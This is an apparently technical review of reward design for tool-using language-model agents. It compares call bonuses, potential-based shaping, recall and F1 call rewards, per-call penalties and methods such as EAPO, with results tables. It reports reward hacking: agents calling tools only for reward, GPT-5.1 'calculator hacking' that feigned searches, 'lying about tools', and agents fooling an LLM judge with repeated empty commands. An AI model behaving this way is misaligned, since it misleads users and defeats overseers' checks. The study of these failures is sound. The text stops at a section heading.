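| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Search rounds before | Search rounds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, WebPuzzle | 27.9% | 37.6% | 1.85 | 2.51 |
| Pangu-7B, WebPuzzle | 30.3% | 38.1% | 1.84 | 2.89 |
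| Qwen2.5-7B, C-SimpleQA | 75.5% | 81.9% | 1.35 | 1.90 |
| Pangu-7B, C-SimpleQA | 78.1% | 83.7% | 1.37 | 2.61 |

WebPuzzle is the paper's own set of hard web questions, and C-SimpleQA consists of short factual ones. The reward experiments compare a strict and a lenient answer grader but keep the rule for rewarding searches fixed, so they cannot show how much of the extra searching comes from the bonus. Rewarding only correct answers on questions that need the web would also push the agents to search more.

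Shi and colleagues list over-searching as a limitation of their method, DeepDiver, and note that it occurs even on simple tasks. They compared the Qwen version with R1-Searcher on four sets of English questions. On HotpotQA, DeepDiver sent 10.4 queries per question and got 58.4% right, while R1-Searcher sent 2.3 and got 57.9%. DeepDiver's lead was larger on the other three sets. On an English translation of WebPuzzle, it sent 14.7 queries and got 26.1%, while R1-Searcher sent 1.9 and got 13.7%. DeepDiver also scored higher on Bamboogle (56.8% against 46.7%) and FRAMES (32.0% against 25.3%), which, like HotpotQA, can be answered from Wikipedia, and it again sent several times as many queries. The comparison is somewhat unfair to both agents, since DeepDiver was trained only in Chinese and R1-Searcher only on Wikipedia.

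The agent also adjusted its effort to question difficulty less than one might expect from the accuracy gains. It averaged 2.34 rounds of search on the easier WebPuzzle questions and 2.60 on the harder ones.

### When an added reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives the classic result on added rewards. It identifies which extra rewards a designer can add without changing which behaviour is best. Adding rewards of this kind is called potential-based reward shaping.

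The designer assigns a number Φ, the potential, to every state the agent can be in. For a search agent, the state is everything in its context so far. When the agent moves from state s to the next state s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. R1-Searcher sets it to 1, and with that value the extra rewards over a rollout add up to

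[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T−1)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the potential must be zero in every final state for the guarantee to hold. The total is then −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every rollout on the question, so the ranking of behaviours doesn't change.

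A bonus of 0.2 per call can take this form if the potential is 0.2 times the number of calls so far. D would receive 0.2 after each of its six calls, or 1.2 in all. When D answers, the rollout ends and the potential drops from 1.2 to 0, so the last step receives a penalty of 1.2. A would gain 0.2 and then lose it in the same way. The four total rewards return to 1, 1, 0 and 0.

A plain call bonus leaves out the final subtraction, so its total depends on what the agent did, and this can change which choice is best. Suppose an agent answers a question correctly 95% of the time from memory, but only 90% of the time after a search, because the search returns a misleading passage. With an answer-only reward, the expected reward is 0.95 without the search and 0.90 with it. A bonus of 0.5 for searching raises the expected reward with the search to 1.40, so the best policy is to search. If searching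 improved accuracy on every question, the same bonus would do no harm, since searching would already be the best choice. Ng and colleagues proved that any added reward that is not potential-based may make the best behaviour worse on the original task, unless the designer knows something more about the task.

The theorem also rules out loops that keep earning reward. The Brown slides describe a simulated cyclist that earns extra reward for keeping its balance and may learn to ride in circles, because turning toward the goal risks a fall. With a potential-based reward, a single step in the circle can still earn something, but Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the agent cannot raise its total by repeating the circle.

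Potential-based shaping does little for an agent trained with ordinary GRPO, however, because GRPO uses only the total reward for each rollout, and the extra rewards cancel in that total. They can speed up learning only in algorithms that assign credit to individual steps, such as those with a critic. Bahrpeyma describes a result that, for a simple learner that keeps a table of values, adding the shaping reward is equivalent to starting the table at different values, which leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

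To make a call bonus work under GRPO, designers therefore have to accept a reward without this guarantee or remove the bonus later. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes PIES, a method that gradually shrinks the added reward so that, by the end, the original reward alone determines the best behaviour. R1-Searcher removes its bonus in one step when it moves to its second stage.

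Removing the bonus restores the original goal, but the agent may keep its habits. If the agent searches in every rollout by the end of the first stage, it has no rollouts that answer from memory to learn from, and it can get stuck in the same way as the answer-only search agents of Tang and colleagues.

### Teaching the tools before rewarding the answer

*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* compares these designs most directly. It trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, with tools to zoom in, rotate, flip, and draw lines and points. Each GRPO group has 16 rollouts, and each rollout can use tools up to ten times.

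Three versions, two of them described earlier, go through the same answer stage. The first is rewarded only for its answer and stays near one tool call per question. The second spends 200 training steps learning to use the tools before that stage, and it makes three to five calls per question. The third has no tool stage but gets a bonus when it calls a tool and answers correctly. Its calls increase only modestly, and it often writes its answer before using the tool, which suggests that it makes some calls only for the bonus.

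The separate tool stage rewards correct tool calls. For zooming, the reward depends on how well the selected area covers the object in the question, and for rotation it depends on whether the image ends up correctly oriented. The reward is the average of the best match at any point in the rollout and the match for the image that the agent names in its answer.

When trained on the best-match score alone, the agent made very many calls, many of them redundant. That score counts only the agent's best result, so another call can raise it but never lower it. When trained on the score for the named image alone, the agent made few calls and explored little. Combining the two scores led to behavior between these extremes.

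| Training | Calls during training | Rotated documents | HR-Bench 4K, single | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 50.2 | 83.8 | 55.9 |
| Answer only | near 1 | 62.6 | 92.2 | 64.3 |
| Answer, plus bonus for a right answer with a call | slightly more | 71.1 | 84.3 | 63.4 |
| Tool stage with best match, then answer | very many in the tool stage | 60.3 | 89.8 | 64.0 |
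| Tool stage with named image, then answer | few in the tool stage | 65.4 | 90.1 | 64.1 |
| Tool stage with both, then answer | 3 to 5 in the answer stage | 77.3 | 91.2 | 67.8 |

The last column is a simple average of the published scores, three of which measure similarity to the reference text instead of accuracy. The bonus for a right answer with a call raised the score on rotated and flipped documents by 8.5 points, but it lowered scores on seven of the 11 tests, including by 7.9 points on high-resolution images. On average it did slightly worse than the answer-only reward, and the version with very many redundant calls did no better than that reward either.

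The full two-stage method gained 3.5 points on average over the answer-only version. Two-thirds of that gain came from two of the 11 tests, the rotated documents and a set of infographics shrunk to low resolution. On three tests it did slightly worse. The tool stage also added 200 training steps and labels showing the correct tool use, so the gain doesn't come from the order of the stages alone. But the order did matter, because when the same tool rewards and the answer reward applied together from the start, the average was only 62.3 and the models often fell back on reasoning without tools.

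Details of the tool reward raised the number of calls in one case and lowered it in another. At first, the agent earned a reward for drawing only when the line or point landed within ten pixels of the target, and it used the point tool 0.23 times per question. Partial credit for near misses raised this to 0.64. For rotation, the agent first trained on a mix of upright and rotated documents, and it learned to declare the original image correct without checking. Training only on rotated and flipped documents cut calls from 6.98 to 4.26 per question and raised the score from 67.1 to 79.4.

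## Calls made only to collect the reward

A reward for tool calls can lead an agent to make too many calls, as the visual reasoning agents did when their reward counted only the best result in a rollout. It can also lead the agent to make calls and ignore what they return, which is called tool-call hacking. The visual agents that wrote an answer before using the tool came close to this.

Counting calls identifies agents that make too many, but it doesn't detect tool-call hacking, because an agent can make exactly as many calls as a question needs and use none of the results. Penalizing extra calls doesn't solve the problem either, since the penalty is no larger for a call whose result is ignored than for a useful one.

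### When extra calls are free

Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, trained language models to answer chemistry questions with specialised tools, such as database lookups and property calculators. One question asks for a compound's identifier in PubChem, a public database, and then for its molecular weight. The weight lookup needs the identifier, so the model can't write the second call until the first returns.

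Every question in the ChemToolBench benchmark has a reference chain, which lists the required calls with their arguments and results. The chains have two to six calls, averaging 3.15. A rollout ends when the agent writes an answer or after 16 turns.

With a reference chain, the software can score the calls themselves. Dariani and colleagues compared several rewards of this kind, including these two:

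- **Recall** is the share of the required calls that the agent made, with the right tool and arguments. Extra calls cost nothing.
- **F1** is 2 × (matching calls) ÷ (calls made + calls required). Extra calls make the divisor larger and lower the score. The penalty comes from precision, the share of the agent's calls that were required, which F1 combines with recall.

Neither reward depends on the final answer. Suppose a question needs three calls, and GRPO compares three rollouts. The table gives each rollout's score, with its advantage in brackets.

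| Rollout | Calls made | Required calls among them | Writes an answer | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 3 | yes | 1.00 (+0.71) | 1.00 (+1.03) |
| Y | 2 | 2 | yes | 0.67 (−1.41) | 0.80 (+0.33) |
| Z | 16 | 3 | no | 1.00 (+0.71) | 0.32 (−1.36) |

With recall as the reward, training reinforces Z as strongly as X, although Z makes 13 useless calls and never answers. It also discourages Y, which answers after missing one call. With F1, Z scores lowest.

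Dariani and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B with each reward for 100 steps, without giving it worked examples first, so that nothing besides the reward's design would discourage calls made only to collect it.

| Measure | Before training | Recall reward | F1 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required tools called | 86.2% | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Calls that were required | 85.1% | 19.7% | 94.3% |
| Calls per question | about 3.2 | 18.33 | 3.06 |
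| Calls to a tool already used | not given | 49.6% | 1.1% |
| Rollouts that ended without an answer | not given | 97.0% | 0% |

The 3.2 calls before training are an estimate from the first two rows. By that estimate, the model already made about the right number of calls, and it learned to make almost six times as many under the recall reward. The share of required tools it found rose by 12 percentage points.

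This follows from the rule for when one more call is worth making. With a recall reward, another call raises the score if it matches a required call and can't lower it otherwise. Writing an answer adds no reward and ends the rollout, so the model can't match any more required calls. The policy that maximizes reward is therefore to keep calling until the software stops the rollout, and 97% of rollouts ended that way.

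The average of 18.33 calls is higher than the limit of 16 turns, so either some turns contained several calls or the count includes calls that the software never ran. The precision and recall figures imply about 15.7 scored calls per question, which would fit within the limit. A repeat here means a second call to the same tool, even with different arguments, so some repeats may be guesses at the right arguments, which the recall reward also encourages.

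The two rewards differ only in the precision term, so the comparison isolates the effect of that term. Two other F1 rewards controlled the number of calls about equally well. One scored only the tool names, and the other gave half its weight to the answer. The agents trained with the three F1 rewards made between 3.06 and 3.16 calls per question and always answered.

The reward for tool names ignored repeated calls to the same tool, yet only 0.6% of calls by the agent trained with it were repeats. The lack of a penalty for repeats was apparently not enough to cause over-calling when they also earned no reward. Under the recall reward, a repeat with new arguments could increase the reward.

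The F1 reward also helped a model that made too many calls before training. Llama-3.1-8B started with a precision of 36.7%, which implies about 7.3 calls per question. After training with F1 alone, its precision rose to 95.3% and the implied number of calls fell to about 3.1. Its accuracy, as judged by a grader model, rose from 24.5% to 62.5%.

### What the precision term requires and what it misses

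This fix depends on the reference chain. A designer who doesn't know which calls a question needs can't calculate precision, and an open web search may have many good sequences of queries. Even in chemistry, some chains became outdated because their tools query live services, so Dariani and colleagues dropped 57 of the 1,623 training questions.

Precision also falls when an agent corrects a mistake. In one of their rollouts, the agent had to convert a compound's identifier into a text description of its structure and then calculate two properties from it. It wrote an argument name slightly wrong, read the error message and repeated the call correctly. It therefore made four calls where the chain has three, and the F1 score is 6 ÷ 7, or about 0.86, if the failed call counts as extra. Correcting the mistake still earns a higher reward than giving up after the error, which would score 0. But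 an agent that corrects itself scores lower than one that was right the first time, so the reward mildly discourages calls that might fail.

The reward also doesn't measure whether the agent uses the results. Dariani and colleagues tested this indirectly by training three models on worked examples and then adding the F1 reward.

| Model | Call F1, examples only | Call F1, with reward | Right answers, examples only | Right answers, with reward |
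|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.5 | 95.8 | 65.5% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.8 | 95.9 | 69.5% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.4 | 95.7 | 65.5% | 68.0% |

Llama's choice of tools improved, but it answered 11 fewer of the 200 questions correctly. The drop may be chance, but it shows that better calls do not guarantee better answers. Scoring the answer as well as the calls did not help in this set-up. The answer score required each number to appear exactly as the tool had returned it. The agents reported 92% of the numbers to within 1% but only 57% exactly, so they often lost reward for harmless rounding.

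### Calculator hacking

The best-known case of tool-call hacking in a widely used product involves OpenAI's GPT-5.1, whose conversations in the company's data start on November 12, 2025. The model sometimes used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this "calculator hacking" in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

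The model does call the browser, and the sum may be correct, but the call brings in nothing from the web. A log that records only whether the model used the browser would show a normal call. The call also misleads the user, because an answer that appears to come from a search may come from the model's memory.

OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), classes calculator hacking as reward hacking, which is behaviour that scores well in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, write that GPT-5.1 "learned to invoke search superficially". A reward for using the browser, with no check on what the model did with it, would have this effect, because the model would get the same reward for doing a sum as for searching.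 The paper, the summary and the post do not describe the reward, so it is unclear whether it worked this way.

Calculator hacking was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's chart of results for the GPT-5 series. OpenAI gives its rate in GPT-5.1 only as a point on the chart. The chart also covers GPT-5.4, which presented invented facts as true in 322 of every 100,000 turns. If calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was more frequent than that, it occurred in more than about one turn in 310.

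### How a simulated deployment would have caught it

Developers usually test a new model on prompts that they wrote or selected to provoke known problems. Such a test can't measure a failure that nobody has thought of. Williams and colleagues instead replay ordinary conversations:

1. They sample real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, remove identifying information and cut each one after a message from the user.
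2. The new model writes the next response.
3. An automated audit searches these responses for types of misbehaviour that are not yet on OpenAI's list.
4. A grader model counts each type on the list, which gives a forecast of how often it will occur after release.
5. After release, the same grader counts the same behaviours in real conversations.

OpenAI applied this method to GPT-5.1 after its release, using conversations with GPT-5. The audit would have found calculator hacking before any user saw it. Calculator hacking was the only new type of misalignment OpenAI knew of in ChatGPT during the period. OpenAI considers the result limited evidence because it rests on a single, fairly common behaviour. The company doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

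Sheahan and Carroll found that outsiders could have seen the problem too. They used GPT-5.1 to regenerate the last response in about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. Calculator hacking appeared about as often as in deployment. About two-thirds of the conversations had no more than two user messages, and all of them predated GPT-5.1 by more than a year, so the behaviour did not depend on long conversations or on how people were using ChatGPT in late 2025.

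That close match is not typical. Sheahan and Carroll list calculator hacking among six behaviours most connected with tool use and longer tasks. For those six as a group, the forecasts from WildChat had errors about 37 times as large as for the other categories.

### The forecast for GPT-5.4

Finding a behaviour is easier than predicting how often it will occur. Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 types of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, measured per 100,000 turns, and then compared them with real traffic from March 12 to 26, 2026. Two of the 20 types concern the honest use of tools. One of these, lying about tools, covers misstated tool outputs and invented results.

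| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |

The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error among the 20 forecasts. The rate was forecast to fall to about a sixth of its GPT-5.2 level but rose to 3.2 times that level, so assuming no change would have been more accurate. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the sample of about 700,000 conversations contained roughly 250 cases (35.2 per 100,000). The forecast for lying about tools, which was almost six times as common as calculator hacking, was nearly exact.

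Williams and colleagues registered their first predictions on March 6, 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a revised set on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecast of 1.7 comes from the revised set, so the team made it without knowing the result.

To find the source of the error, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate its responses in its own conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from the real responses came from the simulation. Simulation differences accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated responses with different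 software from ChatGPT's, and they have since corrected this.

Tools are also hard to simulate because a web page or a file may have changed since the original conversation, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For coding agents inside OpenAI, Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A third model, shown a real and a simulated rollout, mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, where 50% would be guessing. When the simulating model didn't have the extra information, the rate was 11.6%. The test used coding work, so it doesn't show how well the method would reproduce browser calls in ChatGPT.

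### Calculator hacking in later system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026), the report on safety tests published with the model, tracks the behaviour as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". Judging by the name, the behaviour has an advantage that the paper's definition leaves out, since an answer based on a search has to cite its sources and one based on a calculation presumably does not. The card gives the forecast rates only in a chart. It treats the results as a sign that very significant increases in misaligned behaviour were unlikely. The rate of this behaviour then tripled, though from a low level.

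The section on deceptive behaviour in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports some rates that are higher than GPT-5.4's and others that are lower. The rates again appear only in a chart, and the text does not mention calculator hacking by name.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports no calculator hacking in a simulated deployment of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models. This is lower than the earlier forecast of 1.7, but it is still a forecast. When OpenAI tested the simulation on GPT-5.5, its forecasts for misaligned behaviours were off by a median factor of 1.5, but the forecasts for earlier models had the same median error and included the 21-fold miss. OpenAI changed the simulation so much after the GPT-5.5 card that it could not fairly check that card's forecasts against real traffic. The 35.2 for GPT-5.4 is therefore the most recent rate from real conversations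 in these documents.

The paper, the summary and the post do not explain what OpenAI changed to bring the rate down between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, or why it rose again in GPT-5.4. The flaws in the simulation explain only why the forecast was wrong.

### Repeated commands that fool a judge

Calculator hacking involved a tool that the model was supposed to use. An agent can also perform a routine just to look diligent to its grader. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) describe this risk in agents that fix software and work in a computer's command line, and add a reward designed to prevent it.

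The agent first explores the task and writes a plan. A language model then divides the plan into stages, each with conditions that must hold when the stage is complete. Some conditions are simple enough to check with code in Python or Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A language model judges the others, which need interpretation.

The main weakness is that the agent can fool the judge. For example, a condition might require repeated attempts to fix a problem and test it again, and the agent can satisfy the judge by running the same test command several times without changing anything in between. Each command really runs, and the record looks like persistence. Any recipe in which a model judges whether calls were necessary faces a similar risk.

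Wang and colleagues therefore check every tool call with fixed rules, without a judge. The rules flag patterns such as repeating the same command several times in a row or running commands that do nothing. A flagged call gets −1 and every other call gets 0. The rules give no positive reward for individual calls because an agent could collect it by making more calls.

This check is one of three rewards. The outcome reward is 1 if the agent solves the task and −1 if it fails. If the stage met its conditions, the stage reward adds 0.5 in a solved task and 0.2 in a failed one; otherwise it subtracts the same amount. A flagged call receives at most −1, whatever the other two rewards are.

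| Task | Stage met its conditions | Reward for an ordinary call | Reward for a flagged call |
|---|---|---|---|
| solved | yes | 1.5 | −1 |
| solved | no | 0.5 | −1 |
| failed | yes | −0.8 | −1 |
| failed | no | −1.2 | −1.2 |

The training algorithm, a version of GRPO, compares each step with the other steps in the same stage across all rollouts in the group, so testing steps compete only with other testing steps. Suppose every rollout in a group solves the task, and ten steps belong to the testing stage. Nine ordinary steps get 1.5, and one step flagged as an empty command gets −1. The average is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.75, so the ordinary steps have an advantage of +0.33 and the flagged one −3.0. The algorithm therefore penalizes only the empty command, even though its rollout succeeded, which an answer-only reward could not do.

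The protection is much weaker when every attempt in the group fails. A flagged empty command in a stage that the judge accepts then gets −1, which is still higher than the −1.2 for honest work in a stage that the judge rejects. The difference is small, but GRPO's rescaling enlarges it. If half the steps in a stage got −1 and the other half −1.2, their advantages would be +1 and −1.

The stage rewards and the penalties apply only in groups where no attempt succeeds or at least 75% do. Wang and colleagues chose these groups because the outcome reward alone gives the algorithm less stable guidance there. In all other groups, every call gets only the outcome reward, so flagged commands aren't penalized and fooling the judge brings no extra reward.

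Fixed rules catch only the patterns their designers listed, so an agent that changed a trivial detail in each repeated command might avoid a rule against identical ones. The rules could also flag a sensible repeat, such as rerunning a test that sometimes fails at random. Wang and colleagues claim only that the rules largely prevent the most commonly observed ways of gaming the stage reward.

They trained a 9-billion-parameter model and a 27-billion-parameter model with the full method. The larger one solved 77.3% of the tasks in TerminalBench-2.1, a test of command-line work. Across three benchmarks, the models scored on average 9.89% higher than the models they started from, and 5.07% higher than the next-best models of similar size. These gains come from the plans, the stage rewards, the comparison within stages and the penalties together, so they do not measure the effect of the penalties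 alone.

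## A fixed penalty on each call

Charging an agent for its calls removes the incentive to make them only to collect a reward. In the simplest version, the software subtracts a constant for every call:

reward = answer reward − (charge × number of calls)

With a charge of 0.2, the four attempts from the earlier example score as follows.

| Attempt | Answer | Tool calls | Reward | Advantage | Advantage, answer-only |
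|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 1 | 0.8 | +1.17 | +1 |
| B | right | 4 | 0.2 | +0.34 | +1 |
| C | wrong | 0 | 0 | +0.07 | −1 |
| D | wrong | 6 | −1.2 | −1.58 | −1 |

The penalty separates A from B as intended, and training now reinforces A more than three times as strongly as B. But C, a wrong answer with no calls, now has a slightly positive advantage, because D's reward of −1.2 pulls the group's average below zero. The average credit per call falls from −0.09 to −0.63. A right answer after five calls would earn 0, the same as a wrong answer with no calls, and after six calls it would earn less.

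A fixed penalty can also give the less accurate strategy a higher reward. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, each call is penalized 0.2, and an agent answers a question correctly 20% of the time from memory and 70% of the time after four calls. Its average reward is 0.2 from memory and 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1 with search, so it learns not to search and gives up 50 percentage points of accuracy. Searching has the higher average reward only if the penalty is below 0.5 / 4 = 0.125 per call.

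Even a penalty of 0.1 per call can discourage useful searches if the first three calls find only intermediate facts. A rollout that stops after one, two or three calls then gets an average reward of 0.1, 0 or −0.1, all worse than guessing. Only the full chain of four calls does better, with 0.3. If an agent rarely completes the chain, most of its searches will lower its reward.

### Questions that need several calls lose their tools first

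Srinivasan, in *Learning When to Use Tools*, varied the penalty on each call in a small artificial task. The agent, a network with about 6,000 parameters trained with PPO, can think, use a calculator, look up a fact or answer. It almost always succeeds with the right tool, but without it the success rate is 90% on easy questions, 50% on medium ones and 10% on hard ones. Some questions need both tools.

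| Charge per call | Accuracy | Calls per question | Calls, easy | Calls, medium | Calls, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 1.29 | 1.27 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| 0.05 | 98.2% | 1.02 | 0.54 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| 0.10 | 97.5% | 0.81 | 0 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 0.20 | 97.3% | 0.81 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.29 |
| 0.30 | 92.5% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.16 |
| 0.50 | 72.7% | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 1.00 | 53.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

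The agent drops calls on easy questions first, where a tool adds only ten points. A penalty of 0.10 per call cuts the number of calls by over a third with little loss of accuracy.

Questions that need both tools would explain why calls on medium questions already drop at a penalty of 0.30, even though a tool adds 50 points there. Two calls bring a total penalty of 0.6, more than the 0.5 they gain, while a single call brings only 0.3. About 70% of the questions need one tool, so an agent that stopped calling tools only on the two-tool questions would make about 0.7 calls per medium question, and the agent made 0.71. By the same reasoning, it should make about 0.7 calls per hard question at a penalty of 0.50, and it made 0.68.

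A fixed penalty on each call falls most heavily on questions that link several facts, which are the questions search agents are mainly built for. The right penalty also depends on the task. In a version of the task where the agent needed exactly one correct call, it made about one call with nearly perfect accuracy at every penalty up to 0.50, and it stopped making calls at 1.00.

This network had a reliable tool and only four actions to choose from, so it learned a nearly optimal policy for each penalty. A language model first has to learn to write useful queries, and a penalty can interfere with that learning.

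### Why an early charge does the most damage

An agent may search badly at the start of training. In the 20%-or-70% example with a penalty of 0.1 per call, making four calls earns more reward than guessing only if it raises accuracy above 60%. An agent that gets 40% right after searching would learn to guess before it had enough practice to reach 70%. A reward based only on the answer would favour searching whenever it raised accuracy above 20%.

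The penalty causes a second problem under GRPO. When every rollout in a group is wrong, an answer-only reward scores them all the same, so the model learns nothing from the group. A penalty on each call makes the scores differ. If four wrong attempts make 0, 1, 2 and 5 calls, their advantages become +1.07, +0.53, 0 and −1.60, so training teaches the agent to call less on a question it can't yet answer. A smaller penalty doesn't help, because GRPO's rescaling gives a penalty of 0.001 practically the same advantages as one of 0.2.

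Such groups are common. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems and found that 28% to 45% of groups had identical rewards. For one model with 1.5 billion parameters, all eight rollouts were wrong in 24.8% of groups and all were right in 15.2%. He, Sun and colleagues also note that all-wrong groups dominate early training when rewards are rare. These models had no tools, so the shares may differ for search agents.

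The fixed search penalty that Tang and colleagues tested, which cut searches sharply and lowered accuracy, fits this account.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning When Not to Act* that a strong penalty early in training can make an agent give up on tools before it learns when they help. Their evidence is indirect, because they varied the strength of their own, more selective penalty and did not train an agent with a fixed penalty for comparison. A moderate penalty improved accuracy, and a very large one reduced it.

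### A penalty that grows as the question gets easier

The method that Chen and colleagues propose, EAPO, keeps the penalty small on questions the agent mostly gets wrong:

1. For each question, the software samples 16 rollouts and forbids tools in at least two of them. The prompt prohibits calls, and the software ignores any that the model attempts.
2. It finds the fewest calls in any right rollout and gives each rollout an efficiency of e^(−β × extra calls), where extra calls are those beyond that minimum and β is 1 by default. Rollouts without calls have an efficiency of 1.
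3. It sets the question's difficulty to the share of wrong rollouts.
4. It multiplies each rollout's answer reward by difficulty + (1 − difficulty) × efficiency.

Two extra calls give an efficiency of about 0.14. If 14 of the 16 rollouts are correct, the difficulty is 0.125, and a correct answer with two extra calls receives a reward of about 0.24 instead of 1. If only two rollouts are correct, the same answer receives about 0.89.

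Because the penalty multiplies the answer reward, an attempt with a wrong answer earns 0 however many calls it made. The four attempts score 1, 0.52, 0 and 0, with advantages of +1.49, +0.34, −0.92 and −0.92, so C no longer gains from guessing.

The method also rewards searching more than guessing in the 20%-or-70% example. Suppose 14 rollouts make four calls each and two guess. In 64% of groups both guesses are wrong, so the minimum among correct answers is four calls and no penalty applies. In the rest, a correct guess lowers the minimum to zero, and a correct answer after four calls earns about 0.31. Averaged over all groups, searching earns about 0.53 and guessing earns 0.2.

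In rollouts that use tools, EAPO also gives 1.5 times the usual training weight to 20% of the reasoning tokens in each turn. These are the tokens the model was least sure of if the rollout was correct, and the ones it was most sure of if the rollout was wrong.

Chen and colleagues gave their models a search engine and a Python interpreter, trained them first on 10,000 worked examples, and then compared EAPO with GRPO. They scored mathematics by the percentage of right answers, and search by word overlap with the reference answer, out of 100.

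| Model and task | Score, GRPO | Score, EAPO | Calls, GRPO | Calls, EAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 51.7 | 55.0 | 1.13 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, search | 36.3 | 42.9 | 2.54 | 2.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 60.2 | 63.5 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, search | 46.8 | 51.6 | 2.87 | 2.08 |

Across the nine tests, the average score rose by 4.7 points for the smaller model and 3.9 for the larger, and calls fell by 18% for both. Nearly all of the drop in calls came from search. The gains in mathematics depend heavily on two AIME competitions with 30 problems each, where solving one more problem adds 3.3 points to the score. For the larger model, three more solved AIME problems account for about 60% of the gain in mathematics.

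Without the penalty, but with the rest of the method unchanged, the 7-billion-parameter model's calls on HotpotQA rose from 1.99 to 3.49 per question and its score fell from 54.1 to 51.2. Ordinary GRPO scored 54.4 with 2.62 calls, so on this test the full method made fewer calls but did not improve the answers. The tool-free rollouts did not noticeably slow training.

### Free first calls and the collapse in S1-VL

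Designers can also limit the penalty. *Pixel-Reasoner*'s penalty, which *Diversity Over Frequency* also uses, is zero up to a set number of calls and then grows by one for each further call. *Search-G1* (2026) doesn't penalize the first search, and subtracts a single fixed amount from the reward for a right answer that used two or more, with a limit of four rounds. If that amount were 0.2, a right answer after four searches would receive 0.8, and searching in the 20%-or-70% example would give an average reward of 0.56. But a third or fourth search adds no further penalty, so the penalty can't discourage going from two searches to four.

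Exempting the first call from the penalty doesn't guarantee that an agent will use its tool. *S1-VL* reports that an agent trained with this exemption still never called its tool.

S1-VL has 32 billion parameters and can write Python code to crop, enlarge or mark an image, up to eight times per question. Its developers, ScienceOne AI, had already trained it on 72,000 worked examples with image operations. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward of

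0.5 × right answer + 0.3 × consistency + 0.2 × tool efficiency

Each part ranges from 0 to 1. Tool efficiency is 1 when the agent makes at most one call and falls with each additional call. Consistency is the average of two judgments by a model: whether the reasoning supports the answer, and whether the last cropped image contains enough information to answer the question.

One call and no calls earned the same efficiency score, but a rollout with no calls had no crop to be judged. If consistency then depends on the reasoning alone, a well-reasoned right answer earns 1.0 without a call, while the same answer after a badly aimed crop earns 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.85. A call could lower the reward, and could raise it only by turning a wrong answer into a right one. Direct answers were also more stable early in training, and the agent settled on never calling the tool.

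The developers set the efficiency score for zero calls to 0 and moved half of the efficiency score's weight to a bonus for making at least one call. The table shows the combined reward for efficiency and the bonus.

| Tool calls | Original reward | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.195 |
| 4 | 0.122 | 0.161 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.100 |

Under the revised reward, even eight calls earn more than none. The developers report that the agent no longer learned to avoid tools entirely and that the reward rose more steadily. They give no call counts or accuracy for the failed run, so it is unknown how much the original reward hurt performance. The tool-training stage as a whole, with the revised reward, raised accuracy from 86.4% to 91.4% on a test with very high-resolution images and barely changed the score on one of the scientific tests.

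The revision may have created the opposite problem, because a useless call now brings a slightly higher reward than no call. A correct answer gets 0.8 without a call and 0.85 with a useless crop. The developers write that a wrong answer sets the whole reward to 0, so an agent at least cannot get the bonus without solving the question.

### Why GRPO does not bring the calls back

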